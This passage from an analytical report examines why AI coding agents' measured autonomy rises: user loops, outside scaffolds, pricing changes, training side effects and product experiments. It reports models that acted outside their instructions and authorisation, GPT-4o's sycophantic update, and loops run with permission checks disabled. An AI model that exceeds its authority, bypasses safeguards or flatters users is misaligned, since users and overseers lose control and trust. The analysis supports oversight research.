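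| Codex users who never ran two turns at once in the week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who invoked a skill (reusable instructions for a task) in the week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first row mostly reflects who has taken up Codex. Fewer than 1% of active individual users had used it in the previous 28 days, compared with 17.3% of organisational users. Among people who have adopted it, individual and organisational users look much alike, but OpenAI's staff differ from both. The comparison with staff shows how much use can vary with the same product, but their circumstances are so different that it can't separate the effects of skill, cost and encouragement.

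Comparing usage across dates is more helpful. Johnston and colleagues report that usage in outside organisations by June 2026 looked quite similar to OpenAI's own in the second half of 2025. The organisations had better models by then than OpenAI's staff had used the year before, yet they had moved no further towards agents. That is hard to explain if model capability determines how quickly people move towards agents. OpenAI's staff may have had some models before customers did, but early access would explain the lag only if it gave them a head start of six months or more.

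Growth also differed between the groups. At the 99th percentile, total daily running time rose by about 25% for organisational users during the period observed, 50% for individuals and nearly 88% for OpenAI's staff since early April. New models alone would produce such different growth only if they helped some people more than others. This may well be the case, because someone who already runs five agents can use a better model in all of them at once.

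Cursor, which groups users by how many tokens they use, reports a similar spread. Among its power users, the most engaged group, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the 50th and 90th percentiles. On June 29, 2026, 81% of power users and 15% of the middle group used subagents. Running several agents uses more tokens, so some of the gap comes from how Cursor defines the groups.

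### Customers who stay on an old model

A pinned model allows a more direct test of whether capability explains a rise in autonomy. If a customer stays on the same version and autonomy still rises, a better model can't be the reason. Suppose the average autonomy of actions by customers on the old version rises from 4.0 to 4.3 on Anthropic's ten-point scale, while the average for customers who upgraded rises from 4.0 to 5.0. Something other than the new model caused the first group's 0.3-point rise. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the new model accounts for the other 0.7 points of the second group's rise.

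Customers who upgrade usually differ from those who stay on the old model. A bank may stay to avoid repeating thorough tests of its system. Another customer may stay because the old version is cheap, or because nobody has looked at the program since its author left. Customers with the most ambitious plans have the strongest reason to upgrade, and their AI use might have become more autonomous on the old model too. A simple comparison of the two groups then overstates the new model's effect and understates user-led change.

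Departures can also distort the average among the customers who remain. If ten customers are on the old version, five with an autonomy score of 3 and five with a score of 5, their average is 4. If three of those with a score of 5 upgrade, the average of the remaining seven falls to about 3.6, although none of their scores has changed. As with individual users, the analyst has to follow the same customers over time.

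Old versions do seem to get enough traffic for such a test. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of open-weight models that companies host for others, found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models received 32% of requests among the models it displayed, and the newer V3.2 about 25%. These shares don't show how many customers stayed with the older models, since some may have started using them recently. According to the paper, a stronger claim of inertia would need data aligned to release dates, or records of how groups of customers move from one version to the next.

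Customers may also divide their work between models. Fradkin found that the coding apps Cline and Roo Code each sent substantial traffic to several models at once, including both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor. The data cover whole apps, so a single user may have used only one model. But if a company sends its hard jobs to the new model and leaves routine ones on the old, autonomy on the old version will fall while the company as a whole delegates more. The test should therefore cover only customers whose traffic all stays on one version, or include all of each customer's traffic.

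Because Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions, a pinned-model test on the API could compare single actions but not the length of unattended work. In Claude Code, Anthropic could instead withhold a new model from a random group of willing users for two months. A gap between the groups that appeared immediately would suggest a direct effect of the model, while a gap that opened after a month would suggest that people had changed what they ask for. However, some customers would go without a better model, and the most ambitious might leave for a competitor.

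Replaying old requests would isolate the new model's direct effect on turn length without withholding the model from anyone. The user gives no input during a turn, so a company that keeps a copy of the user's files can give the same instruction to the old and new models and compare how long each works before it stops. Suppose the new model's turns are 10% longer in the replay, while real turns have grown by 40% since its release. The remaining growth of about 27% (1.4 / 1.1 ≈ 1.27) would need another explanation, such as bigger requests, looser supervision or a change in the software around the model.

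## Loops and scaffolds built by users and outside developers

Anyone who can write a few lines of code can make a model run for longer by restarting it each time it stops, without any change by the developer. The resulting rise in autonomy is user-led. Much of it never appears in the published indicators, and some appears only after the developer has turned the practice into a feature.

### How to keep an assistant running

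A coding agent normally stops when it has finished or needs an answer, and then waits for a person. To do without the person, a user can put the agent inside a loop. One line in the computer's command shell is enough:

`until npm test; do claude -p "$(cat PROMPT.md)"; done`

The computer runs the project's tests and, if they fail, starts Claude Code with the instructions in PROMPT.md. The -p option makes Claude Code work without a conversation and exit when it finishes. The computer repeats this loop until the tests pass. Each run starts with an empty context, but the agent can read the files that earlier runs changed, so the work accumulates. If the loop makes 40 runs of nine minutes each, the agent works for six hours with nobody involved, though no single turn lasts more than nine minutes.

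The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley calls this the Ralph Wiggum technique. According to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026), Huntley showed it at a meetup in June 2025 and published it the next month. His basic loop has no stopping condition, so it runs until someone ends it. Dex says a loop left on too long "overbakes" and produces things nobody asked for, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. An ordinary session with the same model would have stopped long before that.

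The technique can produce a lot of work cheaply. *RepoMirror* (2026) describes a hackathon project that ran Claude Code in such loops with permission checks switched off. The project ported six codebases overnight, making about 1,100 commits for roughly $800.

GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, documents a loop called Autoloop that keeps a set of tests from one pass to the next and does not let any existing test get worse. Autoloop is building almost all of Tsessebe, a TypeScript version of the data-analysis library pandas, one feature at a time. A separate Autoloop program tries to make Tsessebe's sorting as fast as pandas's. A loop with a speed target has no natural end, because a faster version may always be possible.

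A scheduled check starts the agent at a fixed time instead of immediately after the last run. Dex's team schedules a clean-up loop to run once a night and merges the small changes over time. Dex would rather wake up to one small change each morning than to fifty.

People who don't want to write a loop can install someone else's scaffold. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and sends requests to a model such as Claude. It came out in November 2025 and had more than 370,000 stars on GitHub by August 2026, though people can star a project without installing it. One user wrote in Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* that they relied on it every day for coding, reviewing documents, reorganising files and writing summaries.

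OpenClaw's users decide much of what the agent may do alone. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 73,093 first-person Reddit posts about OpenClaw. Relative to how often each part of the agent came up overall, concerns were disproportionately about the conditions of a run, such as its cost, what the agent could access and when it had to ask, and not about the model itself. Reddit posters may not be typical users, and a language model assigned the labels, so the study is better evidence that users care about these settings than of how they set them.

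User-led autonomy can also fall. *I mostly stopped using Ralph* (2026) is by a programmer who released an open-source template for the Ralph technique, worked on it for some time, and now barely uses the autonomous part.

### What the model provider sees

In August 2025, Dex spent about an hour writing coding standards, first with Claude and then with an engineer. Dex then started a loop instructing an agent to make the code match them. Six hours later the agent said it was finished. Dex sent the result to the team, which liked it but never merged it because it conflicted with other changes.

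A model provider would see six hours of requests with no new human instruction. The preparation could look like a separate conversation, and the team's review happened on GitHub. People decided what happened to the code, though their review didn't reduce the agent's freedom during those six hours. Anthropic acknowledges this limit for its API data, where people may later review the work of an agent that seems to act alone, without the company being able to observe it.

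The provider may not see six hours of work as connected, because Anthropic can't reliably link API requests into sessions. Each request usually includes the conversation so far, so requests with overlapping conversations probably belong to the same run. But a Ralph loop starts every pass with an empty conversation, so its passes can't be linked this way. An outside company may also send requests for thousands of its own users through one account.

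Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but its published studies of the product, including the one of about 400,000 sessions, cover only interactive sessions. Loops that use the -p option are presumably excluded. When a programmer moves a job from an interactive session to an overnight script, the agent gets more autonomy, but some of the longest turns drop out of the published data.

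Customers can see much more of their own agents' work than the provider can. GitHub records like those Jellyfish Research used can show what happened to the code afterwards. Osmani recommends that teams track the average time between human interventions and the longest unattended run whose work they accepted. A provider would need its customers' help to calculate the second, because it doesn't know which work they accepted.

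A few loops can also make up a large share of a provider's data. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), a coding agent working alone can make thousands of requests, while even a busy person rarely sends more than a few hundred prompts a day. If 99 customers send 100 requests each and one customer's agent sends 5,000, that customer accounts for about a third of the total. A sharp rise in autonomous requests may therefore come from very few people changing what they do.

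### Traces of automated use

Automated use does leave traces in a provider's records, but none of them shows reliably whether a person was supervising.

| Trace | False alarm | Missed case |
|---|---|---|
| Regular timing | A program that uses a model to sort invoices every hour, with no choice about what to do next | A loop that restarts as soon as the last run ends, at irregular intervals |
| Repeated prompts | A chatbot that sends the same standing instructions with every customer's message | An agent that works through a queue of different tasks |
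| Non-interactive flags, such as -p | A programmer who asks one question from a script and reads the answer at once | A loop that runs inside an interactive session |
| Client identifiers | A person who directs OpenClaw step by step through WhatsApp | Software that hides or changes its identifier |
| Clusters of scheduled checks | An agent that wakes up often and finds nothing to do | A rare type of check that too few customers run to form a cluster |

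Short gaps between runs may be a more useful sign of a script than regular timing. *The Ralph Wiggum Technique*, a tutorial, gives a loop that waits two seconds after each run and then submits the same task again. A person could rarely read the result of a long run and reply that quickly. If this happens fifty times in a row with the same instructions, a script is almost certainly responsible, though it still isn't clear whether anyone is watching the output.

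The same tutorial shows why a prompt is poor evidence of when a loop stops. The prompt tells the agent to print a completion marker when all tests pass, but the simple version of the loop doesn't check for the marker, so it would start the agent again even after the tests had passed. An analyst who read only the prompts would think the loop stopped when the tests passed.

Scheduled checks can raise a customer's average autonomy score just by running more often. The sample in Anthropic's API study consists of single tool calls, so a frequent check counts many times. The cluster for monitoring a system's health during "heartbeat checks" scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and only 1.1 for risk. Suppose a customer's agents make 100 ordinary calls a day with an average autonomy of 4.0, plus one heartbeat call every 30 minutes that scores 8.0. The customer's average is 5.3. Shortening the interval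 to ten minutes raises the average to about 6.4, although the agents have no more discretion than before. Counting each scheduled job once a day would avoid this.

Anthropic can probably already distinguish much of the automated use of its subscriptions. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* lists the Agent SDK (its toolkit for building agents), the -p option and third-party apps as distinct kinds of use. In May 2026, the company announced that it would put third-party tools on a separate credit meter, which would require it to recognise most of their traffic. It could therefore publish each kind of use's monthly share of tokens without classifying any conversations. These figures would show how much work people run through scripts and outside scaffolds, but not how independently the agents act.

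Client identifiers become less reliable when they affect the price. Anthropic does not let outside developers route requests through subscribers' logins on their users' behalf, so a developer who breaks this rule has a reason to make the traffic look like Claude Code. Stricter enforcement could then reduce the measured share of third-party use partly because more developers disguise their traffic.

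### Ramp's weekend test

Another way to look for unattended agents is to check when businesses use AI, because agents can keep running on weekends, when most employees are off. Ramp, a corporate card provider, compared its business customers' token use with their card transactions. Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, reports that Sunday's share of weekly tokens fell from 9.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026. Sunday's share of card transactions was 6.5%.

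A simple model turns these shares into estimates of autonomous use. Let a be the share of tokens that round-the-clock agents use, and assume that they use one-seventh of their tokens, or 14.3%, on Sundays. If all other AI use follows card transactions, with a Sunday share c, then Sunday's overall share is

s = a/7 + (1 − a)c, which gives a = (s − c)/(1/7 − c).

With c at 6.5%, the late 2025 figure implies that a was 3.3/7.8, or about 42%. The 2026 figure gives a slightly negative value for a, which implies no round-the-clock use.

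Autonomous use is unlikely to have fallen from 42% to zero while companies were adding tools for unattended work. The assumption about other AI use is more likely to be wrong. In late 2025, AI use may have been concentrated among enthusiasts who also worked at weekends. If people's own use had a Sunday share of 9.8% then, the data can be explained without round-the-clock agents in either period, and the Sunday share fell because ordinary employees joined the enthusiasts. The fourth quarter also includes Thanksgiving and Christmas, when quiet weekdays raise Sunday's share of use.

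Card transactions may be a poor guide to working hours in 2026 too, because travel, meals and automatic subscription renewals can all put charges on a card on a Sunday. If 4% of people's own AI use fell on Sundays, the 6.3% figure would imply that round-the-clock agents used about 22% of tokens. The 4% is invented to show how much this estimate depends on the Sunday share assumed for people.

A reader commenting under Kharazian's post raises a more basic objection. An agent that closes customer-service tickets on its own still does most of its work on weekdays, because that is when most tickets arrive. If 6.3% of tickets arrive on Sundays and each takes the same number of tokens, unattended agents could use every token in Ramp's 2026 data and still produce the published figure. The weekly pattern reflects when there is work to do, so it is only indirect evidence of who does it.

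The test also covers only businesses that use Ramp, so it provides little evidence about people who run OpenClaw on personal accounts or large companies that pay for AI in other ways. Kharazian doesn't describe the sample, so readers can't tell how many businesses it includes, whether the same ones appear in both periods, or whether a few heavy users account for most of the tokens. The post is also unclear on whether the count includes tokens that employees use under flat-rate subscriptions.

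Ramp's data are still useful evidence against the claim that agents that supply their own tasks and work around the clock account for a growing share of business AI use. Kharazian concludes more broadly that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The data fit that conclusion, but they would fit equally well if employees started a three-hour loop on Tuesday morning and never looked at it. Tracking Ramp's existing customers separately from its new ones would show whether the new customers caused the fall. Measuring supervision would require records of who started each run and who acted on its output, as the same reader suggested.

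### When a user practice becomes a feature

Developers watch what their users build and sometimes add it to the product. The table lists practices that came from outside Anthropic and features that later offered something similar.

| Outside practice | Later Anthropic feature |
|---|---|
| Ralph loop, published July 2025 | Ralph Wiggum plugin for Claude Code, December 2025; built-in /loop and /goal commands, available by July 2026 |
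| Overnight loops on users' own machines, documented August 2025 | Claude Code cloud sessions, in preview from October 2025 and an official feature from September 23, 2026 |
| OpenClaw, released November 2025 | Control of a user's computer from a phone, March 2026; Claude Duet, in testing from October 21, 2026 |

The Ralph plugin is the clearest case because Anthropic kept the users' name for it. Tessl, which makes a package manager for agents' skills, says that users' experiments with the loop influenced the tools and led to the plugin. Tessl dates Huntley's first description of the loop to May 2025, earlier than the blog post that Dex recalls, but both dates are months before the plugin.

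The evidence is weaker for the other two rows. Exame's *Anthropic dá até R$ 1.280 em créditos para usar o Claude Code* (2026) explains that a cloud session keeps running on Anthropic's virtual machine after the user turns off the laptop. Anthropic could easily have built this without seeing anyone's overnight loop. Soha's *Tin cực vui cho người dùng Claude* describes Duet as a proactive assistant that keeps working while the user is away and asks before sending a message or making a payment. The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, accused Anthropic of copying popular features from his software. He had joined OpenAI by then, so he was hardly neutral, and resemblance alone can't establish who influenced whom.

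When a company adopts a practice, work that people were already doing can move into its published data. *I mostly stopped using Ralph* explains that a user's own script lets Claude Code exit and restarts it with a fresh context, while the plugin blocks the exit and sends the prompt back into the same session. If Anthropic records the plugin's session as continuous work, ten nine-minute runs that previously fell outside the interactive data become one 90-minute turn.

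Suppose a group of users runs 500 hours of loops a week, 400 in private scripts and 100 in interactive sessions. After the plugin comes out, they run 700 hours, 100 in private scripts and 600 in interactive sessions. Interactive hours rise sixfold right after the launch, but total loop hours grow by only 40%. The company would credit its plugin with 500 extra hours, although 300 of them came from users replacing their scripts.

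A holdout alone would not correct this. Users without the plugin would still run 400 hours in scripts and 100 in interactive sessions, so comparing only interactive sessions would still show an effect of 500 hours. To find the correct effect of 200 hours, the company has to add up each person's loop hours across interactive sessions, scripts and the API before comparing the groups. If the company meant the plugin to increase unattended work, those 200 hours are developer-chosen, while the original 500 remain user-led.

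The plugin may have affected Anthropic's best-known series, the 99.9th-percentile turn length in Claude Code. The series peaked in early January 2026, just after the plugin came out and, by Dex's account, the technique went viral. If one turn in 2,000 became a plugin loop longer than any ordinary turn near that level, the 99.9th percentile would rise to about the old 99.95th. The plugin can't explain the growth from late September to November. It probably doesn't explain all of the later growth either, since Dex found that it failed in cryptic ways unless permission checks were off, and went back to a script. Anthropic could determine the plugin's effect by recalculating the series without sessions that used it.

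Promotions can also shift work between surfaces. When cloud sessions became official, Anthropic gave existing Pro subscribers a $100 credit and Max subscribers $250, valid only for those sessions and only until October 7. A rise in cloud use during those two weeks would include jobs that people moved from their own computers to spend the credit. An analyst should check whether the rise continued after the deadline.

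### Restrictions on outside scaffolds as natural experiments

A provider can also make outside scaffolds more expensive. A sudden price increase that affects only some users may show how much of their AI use depended on the scaffold.

Anthropic made such a change on April 4, 2026, when it began requiring Claude subscribers to pay separately for their OpenClaw use. Until then, many people had used OpenClaw with a flat-rate subscription, even though Latent Space had reported in February that Anthropic was blocking this. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) quotes Anthropic's email to customers as saying that these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". The Next Web (2026) put the increase in users' costs at up to 50 times. The Forrester writer faced costs of $25 to $50 a day, or about $750 to $1,500 a month, compared with $100 or $200 for a Max subscription.

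Two groups could serve as comparisons. People who already paid for OpenClaw through an API key saw no change in price. Subscribers who used other scaffolds kept the old terms for a few more weeks, because the policy reached OpenClaw first. If unattended work fell among subscribers who used OpenClaw and held steady in both comparison groups, a difference-in-differences estimate would give the effect of the restriction.

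But autonomy could fall on Claude subscriptions without falling overall. Some users presumably bought API access and ran the same agents as before, which would make API traffic look more autonomous in April. Others may have moved to Claude Code's own loops or to OpenAI, whose employees had publicly invited OpenClaw users in February. Anthropic could track people who stayed on Claude if it linked their subscription and API accounts, but it could not tell whether someone who left had taken an agent to OpenAI or stopped using agents.

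The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that affected users got a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, which would delay part of the response past the cutoff date. OpenClaw's latest release also used Claude's cache more efficiently, thanks to improvements by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. This lowered costs for people who had to switch to the API. It would also have lowered costs for the API-key group and could have led its members to run their agents more, so that group wasn't entirely unaffected.

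Cherny's contribution also makes the rise in OpenClaw use harder to classify. For Anthropic, the rise would ordinarily be user-led, but an Anthropic employee improved the scaffold while the company was raising the price of using it. Some of the same growth may have been developer-chosen at OpenAI, which employed OpenClaw's creator and whose staff welcomed OpenClaw users.

The pricing changes after April are harder to use because an analyst without billing records couldn't tell which price applied to each user. Anthropic announced in May that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside tools, then paused the plan on June 15 and said that third-party apps still drew on ordinary subscription limits. Yet in July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reported that Pi, another outside coding agent, displayed a warning about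 separate per-token charges and that Anthropic billed its use that way.

On October 7, Anthropic began giving Max and Team subscribers monthly API credits, which they can spend on their own agents. Pro subscribers got none, which allows a cleaner comparison. According to Soha, the credit is $100 or $200 a month for individual subscribers, depending on the plan. Max subscribers are heavier users, so Anthropic would have to check whether their agent use was already growing faster before October. If their total unattended work across subscriptions and the API rose after the change relative to Pro subscribers', the cost of running agents had been limiting it. If their API use rose but scripted use of their subscriptions fell by the same amount, the credits had only moved work from subscriptions to the API.

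## Side effects of training and product experiments

People who build loops want the agent to work unattended, but autonomy can also rise unintentionally when a developer changes the model's training or the product for another purpose. Usage records alone rarely reveal this side effect. For example, a model that asks fewer questions because of a new training reward produces much the same records as one whose users have learned to write clearer instructions.

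### Rewarding finished tasks

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule rates the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a coding agent, the score may depend only on whether the finished program passes its tests.

Suppose a task leaves out something only the user knows, such as which of two file formats they want. A model that guesses succeeds with probability g. If nobody answers questions during training, a model that stops to ask scores nothing, so guessing is the better policy even when g is only 10%. If the training includes a simulated user who answers, asking leads to success with probability q but may carry a penalty c for bothering the user. Asking then pays only if

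q − c > g.

If q is 0.9 and g is 0.5, the model learns to ask as long as the penalty stays below 0.4. A developer who raises the penalty from 0.3 to 0.5 to spare users trivial questions also teaches the model to guess the file format.

An agent can also exceed its authority along the way and still score well for its finished work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Pochampally and colleagues in which users often regretted this even when the final output counted as a success. A reward based on that output would reinforce the behaviour the users regretted.

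Two experiments show how readily a model's rate of asking questions changes with its reward. *SpeakRL* (2025) rewarded a model for the quality of its clarifying questions, not for completing the task, and its success rate was 80% higher than the base model's. *Asking What Matters* (2026) rewarded questions that were relevant to a programming task and that users could answer. The resulting model performed as well as GPT-5 while asking 3.0 questions on average instead of 5.1. The researchers intended both changes, but a reward designed for something else could presumably change the rate as a side effect.

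Agents sometimes guess when they should ask. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) removed a requirement from tasks in simulated environments, such as the rule for which box a result belongs in. An agent that asked about the missing requirement received the full task. In some of the failures the researchers inspected, the agent picked a box without asking. Attributing this to training would require running the same test on a model before and after its reinforcement learning.

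### How often a model stops to ask

Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, which is a starting point for tracking training side effects. In the sample of 500,000 interactive sessions, Claude Code also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and the difference grew with complexity. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The finding is a snapshot, while a training side effect would show up as a fall in the asking rate from one model version to the next. An average over all tasks could hide that fall.

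| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns spent on complex tasks | 30% | 60% |
| Turns in which the model asks, simple tasks | 4% | 3% |
| Turns in which the model asks, complex tasks | 9% | 7% |
| Turns in which the model asks, all tasks | 5.5% | 5.4% |

The new model asks questions about a quarter less often at both levels of difficulty, but its overall rate is almost unchanged because people give it harder tasks. With the old mix of tasks, its overall rate would be 4.2%, which shows the fall. If the turns are independent, about 5,600 complex turns per model would be enough to measure the 2-point drop on complex tasks to within a point, and a company with Anthropic's traffic could do this every week.

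Tasks of equal difficulty can still come with different instructions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for users with different habits, found that the wording of a request strongly affects how often agents ask questions. When the task was to take some action, agents asked a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review first, and in 16% of cases where the user told the agent to act. If experienced users learn to write "go ahead without checking", agents will ask less often even if the model hasn't changed.

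Running successive versions of a model on the same requests, some with a requirement deleted, avoids this problem. On *PersonaCUABench*'s information tasks, where users most often left things out, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of the cases with omissions and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. These models come from different companies, so the differences between them don't show a trend, but running the same test on a series of one company's models would show whether there is one.

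The test should also record what the questions are about. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were not about a requirement. A training change could therefore remove about three quarters of the questions with little harm to users, or it could remove only the quarter about omitted requirements and leave the models to guess what those requirements were.

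A better model may also ask less because it can find the answer itself. Anthropic's list of reasons why Claude Code stops helps to distinguish this from a training side effect. Claude stops to gather diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. A more capable model might run the diagnosis unaided, but it can't look up a preference that the user never wrote down. A drop only in diagnostic stops would therefore suggest better capability, while fewer questions about the same vague requests would make a training side effect more likely. Interruptions are another check, because users supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of them. If these interruptions become more common as Claude asks less, users are volunteering information that Claude used to ask for.

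To find out which training decision was responsible, the company could train a version of the model without the suspected reward and compare how often the two versions ask the user questions.

### Models that exceeded their instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. The company had trained a model to work for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. In evaluations and limited internal use, it sometimes acted outside its instructions. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring of whole runs and later restored limited access. OpenAI intended the persistence but not the unauthorised actions, so those actions fit the definition of a side effect. A reward for persistence may not fully explain them, because OpenAI also found that its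 models remembered instructions less well during long runs and that training them to remember helped.

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness" but fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation. Laziness here means stopping before the task is complete. The two results may have a common cause, because training a model not to give up could also train it not to check back. OpenAI hasn't established this, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company still planned to investigate the cause of the regression. If OpenAI had released the model anyway, any resulting increase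 in autonomy would have been a side effect it had foreseen.

Training can also move the trait the other way. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, after changes to everything from the pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's evaluations included a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised attacks in simulations. Both findings may be right, because a fixed set of tasks measures change only on the kinds of task it contains.

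These disclosures came from tests and incidents, not from usage trends. Customers never used GPT-6.1 Astra, so it can't have contributed to any published usage series. The disclosures make it credible that training can produce autonomy no developer wanted, but they don't show how much of the rise in autonomy in usage data comes from this effect.

### Experiments that select for fewer confirmations

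Product experiments could raise autonomy without any change to the model. In an A/B test, a company gives a new variant to a random group of users and keeps it if some measure improves, such as retention (the share of users who come back) or the share of the agent's output that users accept. A variant might improve retention partly because it asks for fewer confirmations, and the team that ships it may look only at retention.

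This can happen even if the designers have no preference for autonomy. Suppose the variants they try change the auto-approve rate by amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation σ of 1 point, and that these effects have a correlation ρ of 0.5 with the measured effects on retention. If both sets of effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and the company ships every variant that improves retention, the shipped variants raise auto-approval by an average of

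ρσ√(2/π) ≈ 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.4 points.

Half of the variants the designers proposed would have lowered the auto-approve rate. But shipping 20 variants that each add 0.4 percentage points raises it by 8 points, for example from 26% to 34%.

A single test is unlikely to detect a 0.4-point effect on auto-approval. With 10,000 users in each group and one session per user, the 95% margin of error is about 1.2 points, three times the size of the effect. A test would need around 190,000 users per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A company could instead calculate the effect on auto-approval in each of its past experiments and average the results. Across 20 tests with 10,000 users per group, the margin of error falls to about 0.3 points, small enough to distinguish an average effect of 0.4 points from zero.

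Anthropic's February study, Johnston and colleagues' paper on Codex and OpenAI's accounts of its model updates don't include such a calculation or describe any experiment in which a variant chosen for another reason raised autonomy. Selection through product experiments could therefore plausibly raise autonomy, but there is no published evidence that it has. Companies seldom publish their product tests, so the lack of evidence is only a weak reason to doubt it.

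### When nobody reviews the total

In the example, somebody approved each of the 20 changes, and each approval was reasonable given what the team knew, but nobody decided on the resulting 8-point shift. OpenAI describes a similar problem within a single run of its long-horizon model, where each action could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

Adding up the results of the 20 tests would give a poor estimate of their total effect. The sum would be 8 points, with a margin of error of about 5.4 points because the random errors accumulate. The true total may also differ from the sum because the changes affect each other. Several variants might persuade the same hesitant users, which would make the total smaller, or a shorter approval message might make people more willing to use a new "always allow" button, which would make it larger.

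A long-run holdout measures the total effect of product changes directly by withholding all of them from a random group of users for a long period, such as a year. Suppose both groups start the year at 26%, and by the end the holdout is at 29% and the other users are at 37%. The year's changes account for the 8-point difference, and the 3-point rise in the holdout has other causes. With 10,000 users in each group, the margin of error on the 8 points is about 1.3 points.

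That total includes changes meant to raise autonomy. If 5 of the 20 had that purpose, the company needs another random group that receives only those five. If this group ends the year at 33%, those five changes account for 4 of the 8 points, and the other 15 added 4 points that nobody intended.

Changes chosen to improve retention also affect who stays, which can distort the comparison with the holdout. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 people in the holdout dislike approval prompts so much that they auto-approve 62% of their sessions, while the rest auto-approve 22%. The average is 26%. If those 1,000 people quit, but similar people who have the improved product stay, the holdout's average falls to 22% and a 4-point gap opens, although nobody has changed how they work. The company can reduce this error by grouping people by how often they auto-approved before the experiment, then giving each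 of these groups the same weight in both averages.

A long-run holdout also requires the company to maintain an old version of the product, add security fixes to it and withhold a year of improvements from some customers. To capture side effects of training, the company has to keep serving the old model as well. It must also assign some newcomers to the holdout throughout the year, or the group will contain only long-standing users. Companies could reduce these burdens by starting a new holdout every six months, but they would then have to add two estimates together. An easier check is to run the January and December versions on the same tasks and count how often each stops for confirmation, but this would miss any change in users' habits.

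### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of deliberate changes producing an unwanted trait is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, which made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback, each of which had "looked beneficial individually".

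One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy, and it released the model. It began a full rollback on April 28.

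OpenAI's randomised test measured the wrong thing. A long-run holdout would fail in the same way if the company compared only retention, and not approvals or questions. The length of the test also matters. In its first account, reproduced on its developer forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

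The sycophancy case is only partly analogous to autonomy drift. OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy, so it was clearly a fault once people noticed it. Autonomy is a selling point, and a company may welcome an unplanned rise in it. Sycophancy also appeared in the model's answers within days of a single update, whereas autonomy could grow over months and partly through users' own settings. Users who had stopped reading approval requests would not start again just because the company restored an old model. OpenAI also didn't publish how much each change contributed to the sycophancy, so the case can't be used to estimate how large an accumulated effect on autonomy might be.

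### Tired overseers and unwanted interruptions

Training and users' habits could also reinforce each other without any developer intending it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Besides suffering approval fatigue, users who do less of the work themselves lose the skill and situational awareness they need to catch mistakes. They start approving plans quickly because the plans read well. If the developer then treats those approvals as successes in training, the model may learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim, which makes careful review even less likely.

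An invented example shows why tired reviewers would distort training. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 85% of sound plans and 20% of flawed ones, a gap of 65 percentage points, while a tired reviewer approves 88% and 71%, a gap of 17. If a confident tone raises either reviewer's approval rate by 10 points, regardless of the plan's quality, then tone affects approval less than a sixth as much as soundness does for the alert reviewer, but more than half as much for the tired one.

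Mitchell and colleagues cite research on parts of this loop, including lost skills and users' preference for agreeable models, but they call the loop "potential" and don't measure it in a deployed agent. The loop also depends on developers training on approvals. They note a shift from human to AI feedback, which would weaken this loop but also weaken human feedback as a corrective.

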